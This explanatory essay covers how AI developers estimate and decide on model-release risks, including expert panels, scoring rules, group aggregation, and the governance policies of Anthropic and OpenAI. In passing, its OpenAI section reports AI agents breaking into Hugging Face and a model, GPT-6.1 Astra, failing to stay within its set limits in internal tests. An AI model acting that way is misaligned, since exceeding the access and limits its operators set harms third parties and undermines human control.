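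It is reasonable to assume that a weaker model can't do a job that a stronger one can't, but any mistake in the judgement about Mythos Preview carries over to the judgement about Opus 4.8. The risk may also differ because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited number of partners and released Opus 4.8 to the public, and the same capability can be more dangerous when more people have it.

The August 2026 risk report shifted the focus from replacing researchers to speeding them up. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, though not yet twice as fast. The company's confidence in that judgement matters because doubling the pace is the policy's example of a dramatic speed-up. "Not yet twice" could describe a confident best guess of 1.2 times or a very uncertain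 one of 1.9 times.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the rating for automated research as staying at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, though Anthropic's summary table in February had put it at "very low". thezvi points out that the August report covers events only up to 15 July, which he thinks is now quite a long delay. He would also have liked the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review of the report, to do so.

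Anthropic's later practice follows METR's advice only in part. METR had recommended looking for earlier signs of a speed-up, such as how efficiently the company's methods use computing power. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic writes that it expects to concentrate on more direct measurements of research speed. METR also advised Anthropic to give its survey more finely graded answer options and neutral wording, ask more people, and describe how long each had used the model. Anthropic received a draft of these objections 13 days before it published the Mythos Preview card, but the survey in that card had only two more respondents than the earlier one, and the card doesn't describe their access. There was no survey for Opus 4.8.

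### Panels that estimate harm

Some researchers have tried to supply the missing step between a capability and the harm it might cause. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, published by the organisation SaferAI, object that AI companies set thresholds for what a model can do rather than for the risk itself. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent a large part of the danger, by combining kinds of attacker, target and method of attack.
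2. Break each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators that might predict how much a model would help, such as its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability.
5. Have experts estimate how the four quantities would change as the indicators rise.
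6. Combine the estimates into a distribution of the total damage.

The experts follow the IDEA protocol, answering privately before and after a discussion. For each quantity, they give a most likely value and a range.

For example, suppose that 200 criminal groups each make 5 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is

200 × 5 × 0.02 × $1 million = $20 million a year

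If experts think a model with a certain benchmark score would raise the number of groups to 240 and the chance of success to 3%, the expected damage rises to $36 million.

A computer then repeats the calculation many times, each time drawing the quantities at random from distributions based on the experts' ranges. If the damage exceeds $100 million in 4% of the runs, the panel's estimate is a 4% chance of damage above that amount. A company or regulator can compare this estimate with a limit. American aviation rules already set such a limit for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing, which must happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

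This is much closer to what the invented company's chief executive needs than "unlikely". The main difficulty is the comparison in step 3. Criminals can also use her rivals' models, so a panel that compared her release with a world with almost no AI would blame the release for damage that would have happened anyway. In its risk reports, Anthropic considers both the risk its own systems add and the risk if every developer behaved as it does. Similarly, a panel could estimate the damage with and without her release.

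The results are also hard to check, because there is little data so far on damage traceable to AI. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for slow, diffuse effects such as job losses. The method can miss scenarios too, because someone has to choose which ones to include.

The choice of experts may matter a lot. In an earlier study that Murray also led, two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that someone would succeed in developing malware with a language model's help. They made an estimate for each of a series of increasingly difficult hacking puzzles, assuming that it was the hardest one the model could solve. Without a model, the chance was 25%. On average, the two panels' estimates for the same puzzle differed by 16.6 percentage points.

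### Language models as panellists

A three-round Delphi study with human experts typically takes three to four months, whereas Anthropic published the system cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 about seven weeks apart. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested whether language models could replace the experts.

One model played five roles, including a malware analyst, a defensive security specialist and a compliance officer. In each role, it produced an estimate with reasons. It then summarised the answers without attributing them to any role, and revised each role's estimate.

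To measure accuracy on questions with known answers, Lorenz and Fritz took published results from three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one AI system's success rate, and had a panel estimate it from the other systems' rates in a single round. The table compares the panels' average errors with those from predicting the other systems' average rate. A correlation of 1 would mean the estimates rose and fell exactly in line with the true rates.

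| Benchmark | Correlation (GPT-5.1 / Claude Opus 4.1) | Average error in percentage points (GPT-5.1 / Claude Opus 4.1) | Error from using the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 / 0.95 | 5.7 / 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 / 0.98 | 4.5 / 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 / 0.93 | 5.6 / 4.9 | 16.7 |

These estimates are good, and newer models might do better, but most of the accuracy came from the panels knowing which AI systems they were judging. Without the names of the systems and benchmarks, the correlations on Cybench and CyberGym were negative. The largest error on CyberGym came when the hidden system was better than every system the panel had seen, as it would be for a company about to release its most capable model yet.

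The panels' ranges were much less reliable than their best guesses. The ranges contained the true rate in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated. This is a serious weakness for release decisions, because a best guess of 1% means something different if the range extends to 10%.

The malware questions have no true answer, so Lorenz and Fritz compared the models with the two human panels. On average, GPT-5.1 differed from one panel by 5.0 points and Claude Opus 4.1 differed from the same panel by 12.8, both less than the gap between the two panels. The models can therefore produce estimates similar to those of experts, but the experts may be wrong. For the rise in sea level from melting ice sheets by 2050 under strong warming, both models gave a median of about 65 millimetres, while the human experts gave 120.

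Asking one model to play five experts also does not produce five independent judgements. In a set of questions about ransomware, answers from the same model in different roles differed by an average of 2.4 points at first and 0.5 after seeing the summary. Answers from different models playing the same role differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Changing the model is therefore a better way to get a second opinion than changing the role.

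One of the ransomware questions was also ambiguous. The instructions gave a 30% chance that a victim would pay and a typical payment of $550,000. The researchers wanted the size of the payment if the victim paid, but four of the five roles in each panel started from 0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000, the average over all successful attacks. Lorenz and Fritz noticed this by reading the models' reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again for every role. GPT-5.1's estimates then came within 6% of the human median. Anthropic could have done the same with all 16 of its respondents, instead of going back to only five.

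### Where the goals and options come in

A company can use any of these methods without first deciding what it wants or what else it could do. This is clearest when the questions are not about a release. In a 2026 Delphi study, for example, 272 experts answered questions about AI risks in general. Their answers could help a government decide which dangers to study first, but like other forecasts that aren't tied to a decision, they don't settle what a chief executive should do.

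Murray and colleagues want their results to support "go/no-go" decisions on developing and deploying models, but their method starts from scenarios of harm and leaves the goals to whoever sets the limit on acceptable damage. In their work on cyberattacks they measure harm in dollars, so a patient who dies because a hospital's computers are down counts only if someone puts a price on the death. They could compare more than two options by estimating the four quantities again for a release to vetted users, which would let fewer criminals use the model.

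A panel of busy security experts might not agree to answer ten questions three times, once for each option, but it is easy to have a language model do so. The model will also answer badly chosen questions, so the analyst still has to work out which probabilities could change the decision.

Anthropic's survey was meant to help determine whether the model needed stricter safeguards. The company told respondents this at the start, which may have influenced their answers, and gave them answer options too broad to show which side of any sensible threshold they were on. It would have been better to work out the threshold first, keep it from the respondents, and ask them for a percentage.

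In the February report, the company rated each risk before it considered its wider goals. It then concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because the risks were low and its position let it do various beneficial things. If it had started with those benefits and the available options, it could have worked out how low each risk needed to be, and so how precise the survey had to be. Listing the options would also have meant listing who gets access under each one, which might have drawn attention to the contractors whose unfiltered chats The Next Web reported.

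Anthropic did consider a middle option for Mythos Preview. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so the company gave it only to selected partners to defend important software. Anthropic did not base this restriction on whether the model could replace a junior researcher, and it notes that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction.

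## Why an organisation does not hold one set of beliefs and goals

Suppose the invented company's chief executive needs the agreement of two directors to approve the release. Director A thinks there is a 10% chance of serious harm, and that the harm would be 5 times as large as the release's benefit. Director B thinks the chance is only 1%, but that the harm would be 50 times as large as the benefit. Each director's expected harm is half the benefit, so both want to go ahead.

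The analyst wants one probability and one loss for the record, so she averages their figures:

| | Chance of harm | Loss if it happens (benefit = 1) | Expected loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | 10% | 5 | 0.5 | Release |
| Director B | 1% | 50 | 0.5 | Release |
| Average | 5.5% | 27.5 | 1.51 | No release |

If the company uses the averaged figures, it should refuse a release that both directors want. Multiplying the two averages gives the same result as averaging four products: 0.5, 0.5, 0.05 and 5. The 5 comes from multiplying A's 10% by B's 50, and neither director believes both of those figures.

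The analyst would get a different answer if she averaged the directors' release thresholds. Director A would release if the chance of harm were below 20%, and Director B if it were below 2%. The average threshold is 11%, and the average probability of 5.5% is below it, so the company should release. The directors' opinions are the same in both calculations. The analyst has only switched from measuring the loss in units of the benefit to measuring the benefit in units of the loss.

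### The limits of averaging

A cleverer average wouldn't solve the problem in general. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered a group that combines its members' beliefs and values and then chooses the option with the highest expected utility. They looked for a method of combining them that meets three conditions:

- The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and its values only on the members' values.
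- If all the members give the same probability, the group gives it too.
- The group never chooses an option if every member prefers another.

They proved that only a "dictatorial" method of combining beliefs, in which the group always adopts one member's probabilities, can meet all three. Averaging the thresholds happens to give A and B what they want, but any method of this kind that uses both directors' probabilities must fail at least one of the three for some other set of opinions and options.

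It isn't obvious that a company should always do what its directors unanimously want. Director A might favour a release because she thinks the harm would be bearable, while director B favours it because he thinks harm is unlikely. If A is right about the probability and B is right about the loss, the expected loss is 5 times the benefit, and both are wrong to favour release. A weaker condition, which requires a group to follow unanimous preferences only when its members also agree on the probabilities, allows the group to average both beliefs and values.

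Few directors would let a formula overrule them, though. It is more practical for the analyst to show A and B each other's figures before they vote, because they may not know that they agree for opposite reasons.

### Ways to decide anyway

The company can let one person decide, as the chief executive has done so far. Her choices can then be consistent, and she can still learn from other people. But their opinions count only as far as she lets them, so nobody else's judgement offsets her errors.

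Alternatively, the directors can vote on the options without agreeing on any numbers. A and B would both vote for release, and the contradiction disappears. Voting has its own problems once there are three options, however. Suppose three other directors rank them like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director C | Release to everyone | Vetted release | No release |
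| Director D | Vetted release | No release | Release to everyone |
| Director E | No release | Release to everyone | Vetted release |

E thinks vetting would annoy customers without stopping criminals. C and E prefer release to everyone over vetted release, C and D prefer vetted release over no release, and D and E prefer no release over release to everyone. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. If the board votes between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

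A vote also doesn't produce a probability that anyone can check later, and the board's reasons may not fit its decision. Suppose all three directors would release only if both the safeguards and the monitoring work. One believes that both work, another believes that only the safeguards work, and the third believes that only the monitoring works. Two of the three believe the safeguards work and two believe the monitoring works, but only the first director votes for release. Minutes that recorded the majority's view on each point would seem to justify a release that the board had rejected.

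The company can also have experts supply the beliefs while the directors supply the values. If A and B both adopt the head of security testing's estimate of 2%, A's expected loss falls to 0.1 and B's rises to 1.0, which equals the benefit. They then disagree only about how bad the harm would be, which is a more useful argument. But the directors would be accountable for a choice based on a number they may not believe. B, who had estimated 1%, would want to know why he should give up his own estimate.

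Finally, the analyst could try the formula from Dietrich's *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021). Dietrich also requires the group to revise its probabilities correctly when new evidence arrives. With only a minimal requirement to respect unanimity, he finds that the group must use an ordinary average of its members' values but a geometric average of their beliefs. Here, that means multiplying the two directors' odds of harm and taking the square root. A's odds are 1 to 9 and B's are 1 to 99, so the group's are about 1 to 30, a probability of 3.2%. The expected loss is then 0.032 × 27.5 = 0.89, and the company should release.

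This works for A and B, but it wouldn't if they disagreed more. If B had said 0.1% and 500 times, he would still expect a loss equal to half the benefit and favour release. The formula would give about 1.0% and 252.5 times, for an expected loss of 2.6 times the benefit, and the company would again refuse a release that both directors want.

### Reports that trigger a decision

All of this assumes people say what they believe. Suppose the company will not release a model if the head of security testing puts the chance of an attack above 8%. He thinks it is 10%, but his team has worked on the model for a year and he would like to see it released. If he says 8%, the company can release it.

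Paying him for accuracy seems like the obvious remedy. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating his true belief. Say the company pays a bonus that is $100,000 larger for a perfect score than for the worst possible one. The average cost of misreporting is the squared gap between what he says and what he believes:

(0.10 − 0.08)² × $100,000 = $40

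He will therefore lie if the release is worth more than $40 to him. A small lie barely worsens his Brier score, but it can change the decision.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) illustrates the problem with the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is too likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it, so he has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier proposes adjusting the forecaster's pay to cancel his interest in the decision. For example, the mayor could pay him the value of the kickback whenever she chooses the park, on top of an ordinary reward for accuracy.

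She needs to know how much the kickback is worth. If she knows only roughly, Boutilier shows how to limit how far the forecaster will misreport and how much she can lose as a result. She may be able to estimate the value of a kickback, but it would be hard to estimate what a launch is worth to a sales director who wants a commission, a promotion and the respect of his colleagues.

Another approach is to assume that people will exaggerate and raise the approval threshold to compensate. In an example from *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026), the decision-maker wants to approve a project if its chance of success is at least 40%. Approval is worth 0.09 to the person reporting, on the same scale as the Brier score. Exaggerating by 30 percentage points adds an expected penalty of 0.3² = 0.09, so someone who believes the chance is 40% will report up to 70% to get approval.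 The decision-maker should therefore approve only reports of 70% or more. Everyone who believes the chance is at least 40% will find it worthwhile to report 70% or more, and nobody else will.

This sorts the projects perfectly even though many of the reports are false. But everyone whose estimate is between 40% and 70% reports exactly 70%, so nobody else can use that figure as a probability.

The method works badly for small probabilities of harm. If the release were worth $90 to the head of security testing, the company could move its limit from 8% to 5%, since (0.08 − 0.05)² × $100,000 = $90. But reporting 0% when he believes 8% would cost him only $640 on average. If the release is worth more than that to him, no limit can separate an honest low estimate from a dishonest one. In Lovén and Tarkoma's model, a logarithmic score avoids this because the penalty is unlimited if an event that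 was reported as impossible happens, but no employee could pay an unlimited penalty.

### Experts who don't care about the decision

Even an expert with no stake in the decision may have a reason to lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The company pays experts for improving on the current forecast, but only for the option it chooses, because nobody learns how the other would have turned out.

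The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to report agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If he says so, the company will choose wind, and he will earn nothing because he hasn't improved the forecast for wind. If he falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company will choose solar. His correction to the solar forecast then counts, and he expects to earn 2/9 of a point, so he does better by steering the company towards the investment he thinks is worse.

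Similarly, if the head of security testing says 30% and the company releases nothing, his score can't suffer.

Chen and colleagues prove that a company can give experts a strict incentive to be honest only if every option has some chance of being chosen at random. This would be tolerable for choosing between solar and wind, but a company that used this method for releases would have to accept some chance of releasing a model it believed was too dangerous.

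A company could ask an expert what to do and give him a stake in the result. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows that the payment schemes that encourage an honest recommendation are essentially those that give or sell the expert shares in the project. These schemes can also reward him for revealing the expected utility of the option he recommends, but not for revealing the probability of a particular outcome. If the company also paid him for that, he would have a reason to recommend whatever was easiest to predict, even a project that was certain to fail.

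The chief executive could therefore get an honest recommendation in this way, but not an honest probability estimate such as 2%. The shares would also have to reflect everything she cares about. Ordinary company shares reflect profits, but a hospital's losses after an attack affect the share price only if the company has to pay for them or loses business.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) suggests making forecasters compete, so that one's gain is another's loss. This can restore honesty among people who care only about their scores. But two employees whose bonuses depend on the launch would still both have a reason to play down the risk.

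### Motives people may not notice

People can also shade their estimates without meaning to. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, note that estimates of how long a software project will take are often too optimistic even when nobody gains from a low figure. They list five motivational biases:

| Bias | How it might appear in the invented company | Some suggested remedies |
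|---|---|---|
| Wishful thinking | The sales director thinks an attack unlikely because he hopes for a smooth launch | Experts with other views, imaginary bets against the hoped-for result |
| Excess caution | The head of security testing raises his estimate to be on the safe side | Experts with other views, realistic estimates of each step |
| Favouring an option | The chief executive prefers figures that support release to everyone | Several stakeholders and experts, accountability |
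| Confirmation | Testers look mainly for evidence that the safeguards work | Asking for evidence for the opposite conclusion |
| Emotion | An engineer who is proud of the model judges it both more useful and safer | Neutral wording, a second way of asking |

Excess caution can grow quickly when estimates are multiplied together. If someone doubles each of three small probabilities to be safe, the combined probability will be eight times too high. The chief executive may then reject a useful release or learn to ignore that person's estimates.

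After an expert names a median, the analyst offers two imaginary bets with the same prize, one that the true value is above the median and one that it is below. The expert should have no preference between them. According to Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, most experts strongly prefer one, and it is then easy to persuade them to change the median.

Some other biases are easy to correct because people accept the logic once they see it. For instance, few people insist that two events together are more likely than one of them alone. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt consider all the motivational biases hard to correct, and add that scoring rules were the only remedy anyone had tested. The results were mixed, largely because scoring rules barely penalise wrong answers, which is the $40 problem again. There was only anecdotal evidence that people shade their estimates to favour an option, although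 this bias probably matters most before a release.

Choosing experts carefully is meant to deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest, but this is difficult when the people who know a model best work for the company selling it. Checking answers can also add bias, as it may have done when Anthropic followed up only with the survey respondents whose answers implied more risk.

### The Space Shuttle estimates

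In January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, and all seven people aboard died. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official investigation's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. Feynman pointed out that a risk of 1 in 100,000 would mean NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

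The same disagreement appeared in estimates for the main engines alone. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put the chance of failure at 1 in 300, while the managers they reported to said 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, said 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

NASA could have checked its optimism against the record of other rockets. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs, and that special care might reduce the rate to slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that the Shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

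The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and two of those flights, about 1 in 68, ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew. Two losses are too few to give an exact rate, but they fit the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 well. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing at least two flights would have been about one in a million.

Averaging the two estimates would have been a poor way to settle the disagreement. The ordinary average of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 is about 1 in 200, while the geometric average is about 1 in 3,200, so an analyst could have made the risk look 16 times smaller by choosing the geometric average. It would have been much more useful to ask the managers what they knew that the engineers didn't.

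Feynman suggested two explanations for the managers' figure. The managers may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to keep its funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Scoring rules and accountability might help with the first problem, but they can't supply information that never reached the managers.

Officials' beliefs about the risk and their standards for accepting it also gradually changed together. Before the Challenger accident, hot gas had eroded some of the rubber seals in the booster rockets by a third of their radius. Because a seal had failed in an experiment only when cut three times as deeply, officials said there was a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected the seals to erode at all. Officials didn't understand what caused the erosion, but they treated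 each flight that survived it as evidence that the next one would be safe.

### Information that nobody shares

Groups can also miss a danger when everyone is honest and wants the same thing. In a 1985 experiment, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of students choose between imaginary candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts, most groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, Stasser and Titus gave everyone the facts that counted against that candidate but divided those in his favour among the members. Few of these groups chose him. Together the members had all the facts, but they mostly talked about the ones everyone already knew.

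The same thing could happen at the invented company. Suppose four managers all know the same three reassuring facts about the model, and each also knows one worrying fact that the others don't. Each manager has three reasons to release the model and one reason not to, so each arrives at the meeting in favour of releasing it. Together, though, they know four worrying facts and only three reassuring ones. If they begin by saying which option they prefer, they will find they agree and may see no reason to keep discussing it.

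The analyst should therefore ask each manager privately for evidence as well as a probability, then show the group all of the evidence before anyone states a preference. Averaging their probabilities wouldn't help, because each estimate leaves out most of the worrying facts.

### Betting inside the company

A prediction market is another way to collect scattered information. Employees trade a contract that pays, say, $1 if a product launches by 1 June. If it trades at 70 cents, the traders as a group treat a launch by then as about 70% likely. An engineer who knows the software is late can sell the contract without contradicting her manager in a meeting.

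Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and a third company. Such markets have few traders, small rewards and participants who may have other motives. Even so, Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) reports that the markets forecast better than the alternative methods, despite some biases. This is encouraging, because the traders were ordinary employees with interests of their own. But such markets forecast things like sales and launch dates, so their success is weak evidence that they would accurately estimate a 2% chance of catastrophe.

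*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier study of Google's markets, found that traders' situation affected their bets. Prices were too optimistic overall, especially on days when Google's shares were rising, and newly hired employees tended to be on the optimistic side. People who sat within a few feet of each other also made similar trades, so a market with a hundred traders may contain far fewer than a hundred independent opinions.

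Companies have been slow to adopt prediction markets. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes their record at Google and many other companies as mixed.

A market would be awkward for the release itself. If the company chose another option, it would have to cancel any contract on attacks following a release to everyone, which brings back the solar and wind problem. A contract that pays when an attack happens would also let an employee profit from a disaster they could have helped prevent. Oesterheld and Conitzer's results also imply that experts who advise on a project shouldn't be able to profit if it goes badly.

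The company could instead run markets on smaller questions whose answers it will learn whatever it decides, such as whether an outside tester will get past the safeguards by the end of the month. The head of security testing assumed a 25% chance that criminals who try will succeed. If traders put the tester's chance at 60%, the analyst has good reason to ask the head of security testing what the traders might know.

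## How governance changes the release decision

So far, the fictional company's chief executive has made the release decision almost alone. Real AI developers divide that work among more people and write down who does what.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is a convenient example because it names the people who decide. They work from a risk report, Anthropic's assessment of the dangers of its models, which it publishes every three to six months. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, puts the policy into practice. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

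| | Elite-decision setting | Anthropic's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | One senior person, or a few who act as one | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, joined in some cases by the board and the Trust |
| Whose goals count? | The decision-maker's own | The company's, but it has to explain whether benefits to the world justify the risks |
| Who states the probabilities? | The decision-maker, or an expert she trusts | Staff experts, who may use words instead of numbers |
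| How long is there? | As long as she is willing to wait | Risk reports follow their own timetable, whatever the date of a release |
| Who can object? | Anyone she chooses to ask | Staff, the board, the Trust and sometimes outside reviewers |
| What goes on record? | The analyst's notes, which may stay private | A public report with some cuts, and a fuller one for staff |
| Who answers afterwards? | She does | The same two people, and the next report looks back at some of their decisions |

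Two people normally make Anthropic's final decision, and an analyst could interview both. The bigger differences come before and after they decide.

Staff experts draft the risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then receive both the report and the criticism. The report has to reach a conclusion about each threat and about the overall risk, but the policy does not require a numerical probability. If the report calls a risk "low", one of them may be thinking of 0.1% and the other of 5%, and they could both approve it without learning that their estimates differ.

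A new model can also come out between reports. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it decides the model is significantly more capable than the models whose risks it has already analysed. Otherwise, the latest report may be several months old when customers get access.

### Who can object at Anthropic

At least 200 employees see the complete risk report, and all staff with ordinary clearance see a version with minimal cuts. Until July 2026, all of them were supposed to see the complete report. Anthropic says it changed this because the company is growing and some of the information is very sensitive. That is reasonable, but omissions are more likely to be missed when fewer people read the complete report. For example, Anthropic left its contractors' unfiltered chats out of the February report, which one extra reader with the right job might have noticed.

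Employees can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, either to the officer or to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. A complaint about the officer also goes to at least one director. This protects people who think the company has broken its rules. Someone who thinks the company followed its rules but underestimated the danger has to object through the feedback on the risk report, and the two decision-makers can read that feedback and reject it.

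The board and the Trust usually learn of the decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. They must approve the report only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because competitors' models are already dangerous. This exception is sensible because a company that wants to release a model will find that argument tempting, so more people should have to accept it.

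Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. But Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of sending them the report, and the chief executive and the officer may already have approved it by then. Anthropic hopes eventually to receive the full review before the board and the Trust consider the report.

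An outside review of a report is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits something important. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the first condition a very high bar. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements were good.

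These reviewers add their own judgement, but the company still makes the decision. That would change if a government agency could refuse permission for a release, as the European Medicines Agency can recommend against a medicine. Anthropic writes that outside bodies should ideally determine whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

### OpenAI and the two Astra models

OpenAI puts an advisory body between the people who test a model and the people who decide whether to release it. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets its rules for severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a deputy then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the procedure may have changed.

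In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Reuters, OpenAI said on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in the framework. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls.

On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began giving selected organisations access. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. The version for other customers refuses advanced hacking requests.

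"Cannot rule out" could describe a probability of 2% or 60%, so it is a poor forecast. It works better as a decision rule, because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to treat the model as safe. Anthropic's staff survey roughly reversed that burden by letting people answer "unlikely" for anything below 50%.

Because Astra reached the Critical level, OpenAI restricted its release but did not cancel it. This was a middle option between full release and none, much like the invented company's vetted release. The choice makes good sense, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the danger the restrictions remove, which is the most important number for such an option.

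KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because of safety concerns its researchers had raised. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set for it in internal tests. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

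These accounts describe objections and a judgement by the company's leaders, but give no probability or numerical limit. They suggest that an organisation can stop a release if people who have worked with the model can object, though press reports can't show whether the researchers changed their leaders' minds or confirmed what they already thought. In the elite-decision setting, the decision-maker hears such concerns only if she or the analyst asks the right person.

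### A threshold as a decision made in advance

Developers' policies often set a threshold long before anyone knows which model will reach it, so the threshold is a release decision made in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes this order as standard in risk management, where an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk while it is still planning.

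The main advantage is that people make the rule before they have a model to sell. Suppose that in January the invented company is choosing only between releasing a model to everyone and not releasing it. On the chief executive's scale, a harmless release is worth 100 and an attack is worth −5,000, so she writes down that the company will not release the model if the chance of a dangerous flaw is above 2%. By spring she has promised investors the model, and cancelling it would now be worth −50. The head of security testing estimates the chance of a dangerous flaw at 2.5%.

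Release is then worth 100 − 0.025 × 5,000 = −25, which is bad, but better than −50. Whether the January rule stops her depends on what it would cost to get around it:

| The rule in spring | Release to everyone | No release | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no rule | −25 | −50 | Release |
| Breaking it costs 60 in lost trust | −85 | −50 | No release |
| Rewriting it costs 10 | −35 | −50 | Release |

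A threshold that a company can easily rewrite gives it little protection against its own later motives. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders can at least object. It has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

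The disadvantage is that a rule can become too strict or too lax when a new option appears. Suppose the chief executive thinks of vetted release only after writing the 2% rule. At a 3% chance of a flaw, the rule forbids any release, although vetted release would be worth 25. At 1.5%, it allows release to everyone, which is worth 25, although vetted release would be worth 32.5.

A change in the world can have the same effect. If a rival releases a similar model, criminals may be able to carry out most of the same attacks without the company's model. Suppose 70% of the expected damage would happen anyway. Releasing to everyone then adds a loss of only 1,500 if there is a flaw, and the threshold between releasing to everyone and not releasing rises from 2% to 100 ÷ 1,500, or 6.7%.

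However, every company can make this argument about its rivals. If each expects the others to release, they may all release models that none would have released alone. The chief executive also has a motive to believe that her rivals are close behind.

The threshold is also hard to write clearly. In February 2026, part of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was that AI had compressed two years of progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explained in its record of the policy's versions that this could mean either twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers. In April it chose the first meaning.

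In the company's example, developers normally triple their computing power in a year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive might achieve far less.

In July, Anthropic settled another ambiguity. It decided that greatly speeding up research with AI tools would not cross the threshold if other sources of progress dried up and the overall pace stayed the same, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating.

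Both changes made the question clearer, and the reason for the second is plausible. But the company made them while AI was already speeding up its own research, and the second narrowed what counts as crossing the line. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a change is an honest clarification or a convenient one. This is a good reason to apply the clarity test before any model comes close to the line.

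### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's policy once included a much stronger advance decision, a promise not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, the company replaced this promise with plans it expects to carry out alone and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow unless others do.

Anthropic's main reason for revising its safety pledge is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. *The Indian Express* article "Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up" reports that the company also pointed to the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation. Anthropic had hoped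 its policy would lead to industry standards or laws, but that had only partly happened.

Measurement was another problem. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached the AI research threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

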